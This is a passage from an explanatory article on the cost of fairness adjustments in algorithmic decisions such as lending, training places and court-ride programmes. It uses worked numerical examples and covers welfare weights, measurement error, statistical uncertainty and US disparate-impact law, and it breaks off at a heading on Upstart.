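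A few early defaults caused by bad luck can push an investment candidate's score so low that further loans would do harm. Jabbari and Wang address this in two versions of their theorem. In one, defaults are rare and become rarer with every success, and the bank lends only to people who have not yet defaulted. The long-run relative price is then roughly proportional to the default rate. In the other, the bank makes many loans to each person before it updates the score, so luck averages out and the long-run price is zero.

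They also simulated one million people, 70% of them in the advantaged group, over 100 rounds. The advantaged group's average score started at 90 out of 100 and the other group's at 70. The chance of success rose linearly from zero at the lowest score to 100% at the highest. They compared investing with three other policies: maximising each round's profit, doing so within a small fairness tolerance, and closing the expected gap completely in every round. Investing narrowed the gap and earned the most in total. This happened even though the linear relationship violates one of the theorem's assumptions about default rates, which suggests that the result does not depend on that assumption.

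### Do the assumptions hold?

The limit on defaults leaves very few unprofitable borrowers for the bank to invest in. The theorem allows a default rate of at most β / (N × highest score), where β is a lower bound on the advantaged group's lead, counting only people the bank would lend to, and N is a large constant. With a top score of 100, a β of 20 and an N of only 10, the limit is 2%. A borrower with a 98% chance of repaying is unprofitable only if a default costs more than 49 times what a repaid loan earns. On the $100 and $500 terms, everyone who met the limit would be profitable from the start, so the bank would lend to them without any fairness requirement.

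The version with many loans avoids this limit but is hard to apply. If a success raises the score by 2 and a failure lowers it by 2, a policy lasting 100 rounds needs about 92 loans to each person before each update.

Neither version helps people the bank never lends to, and the proofs don't account for one group having a larger share of them. Suppose that 10% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group are unprofitable and degrading, with a score of 40, and that everyone else has a score of 90. The averages are 85 and 75. If investment raises everyone else to 100, the averages become 94 and 82, so the gap grows from 10 points to 12, although according to the theorem it should shrink. The result can be relied on only when the two groups have similar shares of people who never get a loan.

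Early losses can also take a long time to recover. In the simulation, a repaid loan earns 2, a default costs 14, and scores move by 2 points either way. (The paper prints two of the penalties in the opposite order, which contradicts its assumptions.) The bank's expected loss on a borrower who starts with a score of 70 is 2.8 in the first round. By a rough calculation, the average borrower of this kind takes 16 rounds to become profitable, and the bank takes more than 30 to recover its losses. If each round is a one-year loan, few lenders could wait that long. The wait would be longer if some people at the top of the scale defaulted, because a default rate of 5% there would reduce the profit per loan from 2 to 1.2.

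The relative price can also be near zero when the absolute price is substantial. Suppose an adjustment costs $10,000 in the early rounds, after which the bank earns $1,000 a round with or without it. The relative price is 10% over 100 rounds and 1% over 1,000, but the bank is $10,000 worse off in both cases. If the bank discounts future profits by 5% a round, they are worth only about $20,000 in total today, and the relative price stays near 50% however long the policy runs.

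### The delayed societal cost of unfairness

A lender's own loss leaves out what a refusal costs the applicant. Valdrighi and colleagues added this cost to a two-round version of the lending model. The lender chooses thresholds to minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is the weight on fairness. Unfairness depends on the average cost of refusals in each group, counting either every refusal or only refusals of people who would have repaid. A "Rawlsian" measure takes the cost to the worse-off group, and an "egalitarian" measure takes the difference between the groups. Applicants then return with changed scores, and the lender applies the same thresholds again.

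Under the Rawlsian measure, a small positive fairness weight can be better for both sides in the second round. Suppose the bank with the $100 and $500 terms lends to someone at its break-even point, an 83.3% chance of repaying. The first loan costs the bank nothing on average. If repayment raises the borrower's chance to 90%, the next loan is worth $40. Since the first loan has an 83.3% chance of being repaid, it adds about $33 to second-round profit on average, while refusing the applicant adds nothing. By the theorem, when loans at the break-even point improve the lender's position in this way, every fairness weight below some positive level is a poor choice, because a higher weight leaves neither side worse off and at least one better off.

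The researchers tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on FICO data, 88% white and 12% Black. A repaid loan earned the lender 1 unit, while a default cost the lender 5 units and lowered the applicant's credit score by 150 points. With no weight on fairness, the credit score threshold for Black applicants was about 655.

| Rise in score after repayment | Weights below this are a poor choice | Threshold for Black applicants at this weight |
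|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 points | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 points | 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants did not change except under the egalitarian measure, where it rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4, because refusing more white applicants also narrows the difference. White applicants were the large majority, so under this measure the lender's second-round loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

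These comparisons exclude the cost of the first round, which matters for the larger weights. A loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying loses the bank $50 on average. If repayment raises that chance to 85%, the next loan is worth $10, so the first loan adds an average of $7.50 to second-round profit, and the bank loses $42.50 over the two rounds. Loans to people very close to the break-even point do increase total profit, but a lender that planned two rounds ahead would make them with no weight on fairness, so the price of fairness appears negative only because the unadjusted policy maximizes first-round profit alone.

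Accuracy can be a misleading measure of the lender's loss because it can improve when loans harm borrowers. Suppose a lender refuses people with a 45% chance of repaying. If they reapply and it refuses them again, it will be wrong about 45% of them. If it accepts them the first time instead, about 55% will default. Suppose a default lowers a person's chance of repaying to 10%, so the lender refuses them next time, while those who repay stay at 45% and get another loan. The second-round error rate is then about 30%, because refusing the people who defaulted is now usually correct. Valdrighi and colleagues found this pattern in an extreme version of the FICO simulation where scores could only fall. As the fairness weight rose, accuracy improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay. A measure that counted only the profits and losses on loans never improved.

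### When applicants respond to the policy

People may also stop applying if the bank keeps refusing them. *Simulating Eutopia* includes this response in a lending simulator where repaid loans make borrowers wealthier. Closing the wealth gap between men and women cost the lender about one third of the maximum profit, even over the long run. Equal opportunity constrained the lender much less, but 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender aimed for equal wealth, nearly everyone got a loan at some point.

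Some applicants change the features that the policy rewards. Suppose a score gives weight w to each training course, and the time and money needed for e courses are worth a × e²/2 to an applicant. The applicant gains most by taking w/a courses. With a weight of 1, a group with a = 1 takes one course, and a group with a = 2 takes half a course on average. Halving the weight would halve this gap, but the score would then make less use of a feature that may predict success well.

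Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) study this trade-off for many features at once in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*. Using US census data, they required a scoring rule to encourage similar effort across groups on education, occupation and type of employer. The loss of accuracy was greatest and most persistent between people with more and less education, who already differed on the features the rule was meant to encourage. Between groups defined by age or country, accuracy recovered quickly as the tolerance for unequal effort increased.

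Organisations can respond to a fairness rule too. Fang and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which a parity requirement leaves everyone worse off, including the protected group, because firms have less reason to invest in accurate predictions.

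## Whose value the price counts

Every price so far has measured a loss of something the decision maker already valued, such as profit, crimes prevented or true cases found. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is a cost of fairness. Some treat fairness as a constraint on pursuing another goal, so they count any loss it causes as a cost. Many economists instead make equity part of the goal. The policy they choose is then the best one for that goal, and the "price" only compares it with the policy someone with a different goal would choose.

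### A constraint or part of the goal

Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches*, sets the two formulations side by side. In the terms used here, the first is to

maximise V, subject to a fairness gap of at most c.

The second is to

maximise the sum of (group weight × expected benefit) over the people selected, subject to capacity.

A regulated lender can treat V0 − Vf as a cost, because the bank wants profit, the regulator wants equality, and the difference is money the bank loses. A city that runs a training programme, however, may want both many successes and a fair distribution of them. If it calls the 6 successes lost to statistical parity a cost, it ignores its aim of distributing successes fairly.

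Suppose the city values a success in group B at w times a success in group A. The 30 swaps for statistical parity lose 24 successes in group A and gain 18 in group B, so they are worth making if w is at least 24/18, or 4/3. At w = 1.5 they raise the weighted total from 180 to 183.

| Policy | Places (A / B) | Successes | Weighted successes (w = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 150 / 50 | 160 | 180 |
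| Statistical parity | 120 / 80 | 154 | 183 |
| Best policy for w = 1.5 | 50 / 150 | 140 | 190 |

But a city with this weight would go past 30 swaps and make all 100, because each one replaces someone worth 0.8 with someone worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. It would then select group B at more than four times the rate of group A. To stop at parity, the city has to value equal selection rates directly. If it would give up more than 0.48 successes to narrow the gap in selection rates by one percentage point, it would make the first 30 swaps but not the 31st, which would open a gap in the other direction.

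The unadjusted policy also implies a weight, and so a position on how much each group's successes are worth. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, by Hu and Chen, shows how to find welfare weights that would make any given set of decisions optimal. They find that a person's implied weight is inversely proportional to what that person gains from a little more of the resource. In the training programme, admitting 150 people from group A and 50 from group B is optimal for any w between 3/4 and 4/3.

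The same result shows a weakness in the economists' view. If any decision can be justified by some set of weights, then calling a policy "best by its own standard" means little unless the organisation states its weights before it sees which policy scores best under them.

### Thresholds on the best available prediction

The economists' case against restricting the algorithm comes from Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They consider a planner who has places for a share C of the population and chooses t(g, x), the probability of admitting someone from group g with features x. The planner maximises

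Σ ψ(g) × θ(g, x) × t(g, x) × P(g, x), subject to Σ t(g, x) × P(g, x) ≤ C.

Here θ(g, x) is the average outcome among such people, P(g, x) is their share of the population, and ψ(g) is the weight on their group. Each place given to such a person adds ψ(g) × θ(g, x), so the planner admits people in descending order of that product until the places run out. If the last person admitted adds k, everyone in group g whose θ is above k/ψ(g) gets a place, so the group with the larger weight has the lower threshold. In the training programme with w = 1.5, the thresholds are 80% for group A and 80/1.5 = 53% for group B.

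The weights change only the thresholds. Whatever the weights are, the planner wants the most accurate estimate of θ and gives the model every feature, including group membership. Rambachan and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance". The reasoning is that a planner who controls the decision can ignore useless information, so having it can't make the best policy worse.

Discarding information, however, can hurt the group that an adjustment is meant to help. Suppose the city removes a feature that distinguishes the 100 applicants in group B with a 60% chance of success from the 250 with a 30% chance. All 350 would then appear to have a 38.6% chance. Under statistical parity, the 30 places that used to go to people with a 60% chance would yield 11.6 successes instead of 18, and group B would bear the entire extra loss.

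Gans concludes that the economic approach is superior. This is partly true by definition, because a policy that maximises a welfare function cannot score lower on it than one that obeys an additional constraint. The more useful claim is that organisations should adjust thresholds and leave predictions unchanged. Cruz and Hardt's experiments support this, but the law may forbid thresholds that differ by group.

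It also assumes that whoever builds the algorithm shares society's goals. Rambachan and colleagues study a second case, in which some firms want to discriminate and a regulator can only restrict the features that firms use. If the regulator bans group membership, a discriminating firm will use every other feature that helps it guess the group. If the regulator bans those features too, firms that don't want to discriminate predict less well. Full disclosure of the data, training procedure and decision rule solves this problem, because the regulator can see which features are predictive and require every firm to use them in the same way. The result holds in a model where the groups don't differ once the relevant features are known, and where the regulator wants only to stop discrimination.

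### The fairness–accuracy frontier

People who agree on the facts may weigh accuracy and equality differently. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, ask which policies anyone could reasonably choose. They describe each policy by its average error in each of two groups. One policy dominates another if each group's error and the gap between the two errors are no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The frontier consists of the policies that no other policy dominates.

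This definition covers several views of fairness. A utilitarian minimises the average error in the whole population, a Rawlsian minimises the error of the worse-off group, and an egalitarian minimises the gap between groups. An organisation that maximises accuracy while limiting the gap also has a preference of this kind, and the weight it implicitly puts on equality is the shadow price of its constraint. The two sides of the dispute can therefore choose the same policy and describe it differently.

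The shape of the frontier depends on whether the features are "group-balanced" or "group-skewed". They are group-balanced if each group's best policy gives that group a lower error than the other group. This can happen when a feature means different things in different groups. For example, frequent changes of address may be a good sign among high-income borrowers, who move for new jobs, and a bad sign among low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. Helping one group then means hurting the other, and a policy that raises both groups' errors is never on the frontier.

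Features are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both policies, as may happen when records are more accurate for one group. Liang and colleagues give an example that can be read as a medical test. Half of each group tests positive. In the red group, 75% of those who test positive and 25% of those who test negative need treatment. In the blue group, the figures are 67% and 33%. Treating only those who test positive is best for both groups, but 25% of red patients and 33% of blue patients still get the wrong decision.

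If the doctor cannot take the group into account, any departure from this rule adds errors in both groups, though more in the red group. The error rates become equal only when the policy is wrong about half of each group, which is no better than chance. A doctor who knows each patient's group can equalise the error rates at 33% by making more mistakes about red patients. As in the diabetes example, neither adjustment helps any blue patient, because treatment is not scarce.

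Only someone who values equality for its own sake would choose either adjustment, but some people do value it that way. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money even though it left everyone with less.

In the version published in 2026, Liang, Lu and colleagues conclude that fairness can justify lowering accuracy for both groups if and only if the features are group-skewed. They also consider a regulator who controls the features but not the algorithm. If the features are not group-skewed, banning group membership or any other informative feature is a mistake, whatever the regulator's view of fairness. A ban may suit some regulators if the features are skewed. For instance, if a university may not consider group membership, a regulator who cares enough about equality might want it to ignore test scores as well.

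### Asking people what they prefer

The frontier shows the options but not which one to pick. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an organisation first ask the people with a stake in a decision which outcomes they prefer, then compute the policy that best satisfies those preferences.

Their example is a hypothetical programme of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. A missed court date can lead to arrest and jail. The programme could rank clients by how much a ride raises their chance of appearing, per dollar spent, but this favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. The researchers used records from 2017 to 2019 and assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one appears. They calculated that, under this ranking,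 a programme with an $80,000 budget would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

To include a preference about this difference, they maximise

average value of the decisions − Σ λ(g) × |average spending on group g − average spending overall|.

The first term can give extra value to some clients, such as those who often encounter the police and are therefore more likely to go to jail over a missed court date. The second deducts a penalty for unequal spending, and λ(g) determines its size. Because the penalty is an absolute value, a computer can solve the problem as a linear programme, in one or two seconds for 1,000 types of client and ten groups. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty, a large enough λ makes spending equal, and values in between can produce a compromise that neither rule would allow.

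Estimating λ requires asking people which trade-offs they prefer. The researchers showed 136 Americans a simplified case in which half of the residents were Black, half were white, and the Black residents lived further from the courthouse. Each respondent chose from a chart of options that varied in the share of rides given to Black clients and the number of people kept out of jail. The great majority gave up some efficiency to provide more rides to Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half of the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that in a similar poll of 144 people, only 19% chose the policy that kept the most people out of jail, and the most popular choice matched the make-up of the population.

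A survey can also estimate the weights themselves. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) describes one in which Mexican residents divided money between pairs of households that differed in a single respect, such as income or whether the household was indigenous. Suppose a respondent is indifferent between giving 100 pesos to one household and 75 to the other. The respondent then values a peso for the second household 4/3 as much as a peso for the first, the weight at which the 30 swaps in the training programme break even.

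These surveys are good evidence that many people would give up some value for a more equal distribution. They are weaker evidence about how much a particular agency should give up, because the choices were hypothetical and the court polls did not ask the county's own clients. An average also hides disagreement among respondents. If half want parity and the other half want the most appearances, a compromise may be nobody's first choice, and someone still has to decide how to combine the answers.

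### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Both sides of the dispute need to know how many successes a policy produces. The price of parity in the training programme falls if group B succeeds more often than the model predicts, which can happen when assessors have judged its members too harshly. It rises if assessors were too lenient. In the table, the records can be wrong only for the 30 people from group B whom parity brings in, whose recorded success rate is 60%.

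| True success rate of the 30 people | Successes under parity | Change from 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 151 | −9 |
| 60% | 154 | −6 |
| 80% | 160 | 0 |
| 90% | 163 | +3 |

If the true rate is 80%, the price is zero, and if it is 90%, the adjustment gains 3 successes. Comparing the model's predictions with past results would not reveal the error, because those results have the same error.

As with the seller that misjudged demand, the gain of 3 is not a true negative price, because the original policy was not the best available. If all 100 people in that band would succeed 90% of the time, a city that knew this would admit them all and expect 170 successes. Group B would get at least half of the places, more than statistical parity allows, so parity would take 20 places from that group and lower the total to 168. Parity improved the original policy only because it happened to offset part of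 the error in the records.

Such errors occur in both health care and criminal justice. Rambachan and colleagues discuss a 2019 study of a tool that American health providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. The tool predicted the cost of treating a patient, which is a poor measure of need when some people receive less treatment for the same illness. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug crimes. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend. In that case, estimates based on arrest records also overstate the harm of releasing more of them.

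The true price can also be higher than the recorded one. This could happen if an agency used the same arrest records to offer support to people likely to reoffend. Black people's scores would be too high, so moving support places to them would reach fewer people who would actually reoffend than the agency expected. Errors in a model can also favour the disadvantaged group, as they did for Black borrowers on the lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied.

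A gap between groups does not show which kind of error is present, if any. In a companion article, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) observe that computer scientists typically attribute such a gap to a biased algorithm, whereas economists start by dividing it into parts. Gans lists three: a real difference in base rates, errors in measuring the outcome, and errors in estimating it from limited data. Better data and models can reduce both kinds of error, but a difference in base rates would remain even with perfect records. The economists deal with that difference by setting the thresholds.

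The planner in Rambachan and colleagues' model corrects for measurement error after making the prediction. If the city believes that assessors wrongly fail one in six of group B's successes, it would multiply group B's recorded rates by 6/5. A recorded rate of 60% would become 72%, and the price of parity would fall from 6 successes to 2.4. Biased records are still useful if their relationship to the truth is known. But the one-in-six figure has to come from outside those records, and the price is only as reliable as that figure. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution in criminal justice, where arrests and convictions are usually the only outcomes observed. One partial remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this error.

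### When a regulator misjudges what people value

An adjustment can also fail because it equalises something that matters less to people than the regulator thinks. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, treat each fairness metric as an assumption about what people gain from a decision. Under statistical parity, every loan is worth the same to the borrower. Under equal opportunity, only loans to people who will repay are worth anything, and each group's benefit counts as a share of the most it could get.

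Their main example shows what can go wrong when a regulator picks the wrong assumption. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 2, so the bank lends to anyone with more than a 67% chance of repaying. Suppose there are 2,100 applicants in each group:

| | Chance of repaying | Loans without an adjustment | Loans under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1,400 people at 75%, 700 at 25% | 1,400 | 1,400 |
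| Group 2 | 700 people at 100%, 1,400 at 0% | 700 | 600 |

If every loan is in fact worth the same to the borrower, group 2 is disadvantaged, because only a third of its members get loans, compared with two thirds of group 1. But the regulator looks only at people who would repay. All of those in group 2 get loans, while only six sevenths of those in group 1 do, so group 1 appears to need help.

The bank could raise recall in group 1 by lending to people with a 25% chance of repaying, but it would lose an average of 1.25 on each of these loans. It is cheaper to close the recall gap by refusing 100 reliable borrowers in group 2. The share of group 2 that gets loans then falls from 1/3 to 2/7, the bank's profit falls from 1,050 to 950, and group 1 gains nothing. A report that gave only the price of 9.5% and the recall gap of zero would make this look like a reasonable exchange.

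Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that if the regulator is right about which group is disadvantaged, equalising the assumed benefit cannot leave that group worse off, even if the regulator misjudges how much people value the loans. The bank earns the most from each group at the level of benefit it would choose without the adjustment, and less the further it moves from that level. The most profitable common level therefore lies between the two original ones, so the group that starts lower either moves up or stays where it is. Everyone in that group who would have received a loan before the adjustment still receives one.

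A group that is "not worse off" may still gain nothing. Under statistical parity in the same example, the bank would halve its lending to group 1 and leave lending to group 2 unchanged, because it would lose even more by lending to people who are certain to default. The proof also relies on borrowers gaining from loans on average, so it does not rule out later harm to borrowers who default.

The guarantee also holds only if the bank can set the best threshold for each group. Hu and Chen trained a more restricted method, which separates selected from rejected people with a single straight boundary, under a fairness constraint. They proved that tightening the constraint can reduce the number of people selected in both groups, and demonstrated this on US census data.

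## Reporting the price together with the fairness gained

The lending example from Ben-Porat and colleagues showed that an adjustment can close a gap at a seemingly reasonable price and still help nobody. An organisation that publishes a price of fairness therefore also needs to publish enough detail for readers to see what changed and for whom.

### Building the report

The organisation first describes the decision, the number of places and the two policies it is comparing, and confirms that the unadjusted policy is the best available. For the training programme, the unadjusted policy admits the 200 applicants with the best predicted chances of success, and the adjusted policy admits 20% of each group.

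It then states what it counts as value and what each percentage is a share of. Next, it gives each group's rate on every fairness metric the data allow, including those the adjustment was not meant to equalise. Reporting only the gaps between groups is not enough, because a gap can close when one group gains or when the other loses.

| | No adjustment | Statistical parity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
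| Expected successes | 160 | 154 | −6 (3.75% of gross value) |
| Net value | $100,000 | $94,000 | −$6,000 (6% of net value) |
| Selection rate (A / B) | 25% / 12.5% | 20% / 20% | Gap falls from 12.5 points to 0 |
| Recall (A / B) | 40% / 22.9% | 32% / 33.1% | Gap falls from 17.1 points to 1.1, now in favour of B |
| False positive rate (A / B) | 10% / 4.4% | 8% / 9.8% | Gap falls from 5.6 points to 1.8, now higher for B |
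| Precision (A / B) | 80% / 80% | 80% / 72.5% | Gap rises from 0 to 7.5 points |

The last row, precision, is easy to leave out, but it will matter most to someone who thinks the programme should apply one standard to everyone. Precision was equal before the adjustment and is unequal after it, because the programme now admits some people from group B with a 60% chance of success but nobody from group A with less than an 80% chance. Recall improves on this measure of fairness, since equal selection rates also remove nearly all of the recall gap.

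Next, the organisation reports the 30 swaps and their effect on each group. Expected successes fall from 120 to 96 in group A and rise from 40 to 58 in group B. The other 170 places go to the same people as before. If the programme knows the ages, incomes or home areas of the 60 people affected, it should report those too. In the Swiss employment study, both those who lost and those who gained were mostly older and poorly paid, which no comparison of group averages would have shown.

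Finally, a few points on the frontier let readers judge whether the programme should have stopped earlier or gone further.

| Swaps | Net value | Selection-rate gap | Ratio of selection rates (B / A) | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 12.5 points | 0.50 | 17.1 points |
| 10 | $98,000 | 8.3 points | 0.64 | 11.0 points |
| 20 | $96,000 | 4.2 points | 0.81 | 5.0 points |
| 25 | $95,000 | 2.1 points | 0.90 | 1.9 points |
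| 30 | $94,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.1 points, in favour of B |

Which row of the table is best depends on how much the city values successes in each group, or equality itself. The city should decide this before it sees the results.

### How uncertain is a loss of six successes?

The figures of 160 and 154 are averages, and the actual totals will vary by chance from year to year. A person with an 80% chance of success adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance of the total, and a person with a 60% chance adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

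Suppose the programme runs the unadjusted policy with one cohort and the adjusted policy with another cohort just like it. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.16 + 170 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.24) = √66.4 ≈ 8.1 successes.

The 95% interval around a measured loss of 6 would run from a loss of 22 to a gain of 10, which is nearly useless. Most of this noise comes from people whom the adjustment does not affect. If the programme instead works with a single cohort, the 170 people whom both policies admit cancel out, and only the 60 swapped people matter:

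√(30 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.24) = √12 ≈ 3.5 successes.

The interval now runs from a loss of 12.8 to a gain of 0.8.

The second method requires knowing how all 60 people would do if admitted, but the programme normally learns the outcomes of only the 30 it admits. It could pay $9,000 for 30 extra places in one cohort and admit all 60. Or it could hold a lottery that gives places to 15 of the 30 people in each group. Scaling up the difference between the two sets of 15 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 30 × √(0.16/15 + 0.24/15), or 4.9 successes, which is larger than 3.5 but still much smaller than 8.1.

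### Claiming that a loss is not material

Even the narrower interval includes zero, so the programme could announce "no statistically significant loss" while losing 6 successes a year. As with the four public programmes, a claim of "no material loss" requires setting a margin in advance and showing that the whole interval lies below it. Medical researchers use this approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a cheaper or safer treatment is not much less effective than the standard one.

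Suppose the margin is 8 successes per cohort, which is 5% of 160. If the measured loss averages 6, the programme needs 12 cohorts of swapped people to bring the top of the interval below 8. Comparing separate cohorts instead would take 64 pairs. With a margin of 13, a single cohort of swapped people could be enough. With a margin of 5, the claim that the loss is smaller than the margin would be false, and collecting more data would not change that.

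The programme has to choose the margin without using the data, because if it chose afterwards, it could always pick one just above the top of its interval. The margin also should not be larger than the benefit at stake. In the blood-donation experiment, where Enouen and colleagues measured treatment, outcomes and economic value together, the error margins were so wide that more than half of the gain from targeting could have been lost without being detected.

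These standard deviations cover only luck, and do not allow for errors in the predicted chances themselves.

### The evidence needed to choose the fair policy

So far the programme could tell which policy was fair by counting selection rates. When fairness is measured by recall or waiting times, an organisation has to estimate the fairness gap as well as the policy's value. Liu and colleagues therefore report an implementation cost, the number of observations needed to choose the best fair policy reliably, alongside the operating cost, V0 − Vf. They also define the extra data due to fairness as the number of observations needed with a fairness target minus the number needed without one, because an organisation would need some data to rank its policies even with no target.

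A simple case shows why metrics with the same operating cost can differ in implementation cost. Suppose one group of callers waits exactly five minutes longer than another at every point in the distribution. The averages then differ by five minutes, and so do the 90th percentiles and the averages of the longest tenth of waits. A tolerance of six minutes accepts this policy on all three metrics, and a tolerance of four rejects it on all three. If every policy under consideration has this pattern, the price is the same whichever metric the organisation uses. The 90th percentile is harder to estimate, however, because few waits are close to it. Compared with the average, checking it to the same precision takes

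0.9 × 0.1 / (variance of waits × square of their density at the 90th percentile)

times as many observations. That comes to 2.9 times as many if waits follow a normal distribution and 9 times as many if they follow an exponential one, which has a longer tail.

Simulations showed the same pattern. In a test with ten policies and two groups, all three metrics had the same price at each tolerance. When waits had a heavy tail, choosing the correct policy 95% of the time took more than three times as much data when the metric was the longest tenth of waits as when it was the average wait. Liu and colleagues also simulated an emergency department with 12 routing and priority rules, setting the tolerances so that each metric led to the same best rule at the same price. There, 5,000 simulated observations were enough to reach a target of 85% reliability for average waits but not for the other two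 metrics.

The tolerance matters as much as the metric. In another test, tightening it from 0.1025 to 0.098 left the best fair policy unchanged, so the operating cost stayed the same. With 10,000 observations, the two best methods found that policy more than 70% of the time at the looser tolerance, but no method did so that often at the tighter one. Collecting data where the decision is close helps. The method that performed best overall concentrated its observations on policies near the tolerance or near each other in value, while methods that ignored the fairness target often selected an unfair policy.

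These simulations compare only a few candidate policies, and the exact multiples will differ elsewhere, but the same problem arises in the training programme. Statistical parity leaves a recall gap of 1.1 points. The gap measured in a single cohort would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, even if the programme could learn how all 1,000 applicants would have done. It would take about 2 cohorts to confirm that the gap is below 5 points, 8 to confirm that it is below 3, and 36 to confirm that it is below 2, so a city that promised a gap of "at most 2 points" could not check for decades whether it had kept that promise.

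### Gaps that close only on paper

An organisation can meet a fairness target exactly on its predictions and still miss it in reality. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, measured how much of the gap remains, using US census records in which income stands in for the benefit of a decision. A model predicted each person's income without using race and explained about 41% of the variation. A simulated decision maker selected the 30% of people who would maximise total predicted income. The fairness gap was the difference between white and Black respondents in the total income of those selected, divided by the size of each group. The adjustment required this gap to be zero when calculated from predicted incomes.

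| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| True gap without an adjustment | $19,112 | $16,357 |
| Predicted gap after the adjustment | 0 | 0 |
| True gap after the adjustment | $6,577 | $5,846 |
| Share of the original gap that remains | 34.4% | 35.7% |

Osei repeated the analysis with ten random splits of the data in each state. In California, the share that remained stayed between 29% and 40%.

In a separate simulation, increasing the number of people from 500 to 8,000 made the remaining gap less variable but no smaller on average. Osei concludes that more data does not correct the gap. But the simulation held the size of the prediction errors fixed, so it shows only that applying equally inaccurate predictions to more people does not narrow the average gap. More training data or better information about each person could still reduce the errors.

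The arithmetic also points to a specific kind of prediction error, because the true gap differs from the predicted one only if the model's average error among the people selected differs between the groups. If predictions were right on average within each group at every level, individual errors would cancel out and the true gap would be close to zero. In both states, then, the model must have overestimated the incomes of selected Black respondents relative to those of selected white respondents. The lending model that Coots and colleagues studied, which also left out race, erred in the same direction.

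In the training programme, the equivalent target is an equal number of successes per applicant. Without an adjustment, the figures are 20% for group A and 10% for group B. Giving 115 places to A and 85 to B brings both predicted figures to about 15.3%. If the 35 people admitted from group B's 60% band actually succeed 50% of the time, group B's true figure is 14.4%. About a tenth of the original gap then remains, but a report based on the predictions shows no gap.

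The programme can find such errors by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group for an earlier cohort, if the outcome data are accurate. It should report the predicted gap when it makes its decisions and the true gap once outcomes are known, and label each one clearly.

### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, a legal claim can also depend on comparing value with fairness. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

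The best-known screen for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's. The training programme starts at a ratio of 0.50 and passes the 0.8 threshold after 20 swaps, which cost $4,000 and leave a recall gap of 5 points.

The same gap in selection rates can produce very different ratios. Rates of 21.7% and 17.5% pass with a ratio of 0.81, but rates of 9.2% and 5%, which are also 4.2 points apart, fail badly with a ratio of 0.54. In small groups, chance alone can produce a failure. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. A report should therefore give the ratio, the gap and the number of people in each group.

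### Alternatives that serve the same need

Failing the screen does not make a policy unlawful. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases. First, the plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact. The employer may then answer that the practice serves an important business goal. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal without undue hardship. The price of fairness is relevant at this last step because V0 − Vf measures how much worse the alternative serves the goal.

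Separate thresholds by race would risk a claim of disparate treatment, so firms usually look for another model that applies one rule to everyone. They do this by dropping some variables or changing the training settings. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* recommends searching across model types as well as within one type.

Courts and regulators have differed on how large a loss an alternative can involve and still qualify. Some courts have asked for an alternative that is "equally effective". The Department of Housing and Urban Development has taken the looser view that an alternative does not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost" (quoted in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025). Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition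 will work and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

Lenders have had to choose their own limits. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), people who work on fair-lending programmes complained that regulators had never specified how to test for disparities. Some described building thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest one that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. This pre-set margin limits only the loss in predictive performance. Profit can fall by much more, so a lender should also state its margin in money.

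Nobody can search every possible model, and a firm may fear that a plaintiff will always find a fairer one by searching longer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* provides a procedure that a firm can use to show it has searched enough. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives regulators a statistical test of the hypothesis that no alternative is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence that such an alternative exists, but failing to reject it may only mean that there is too little data, as with a loss that is "not significant".

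### A documented case: Upstart

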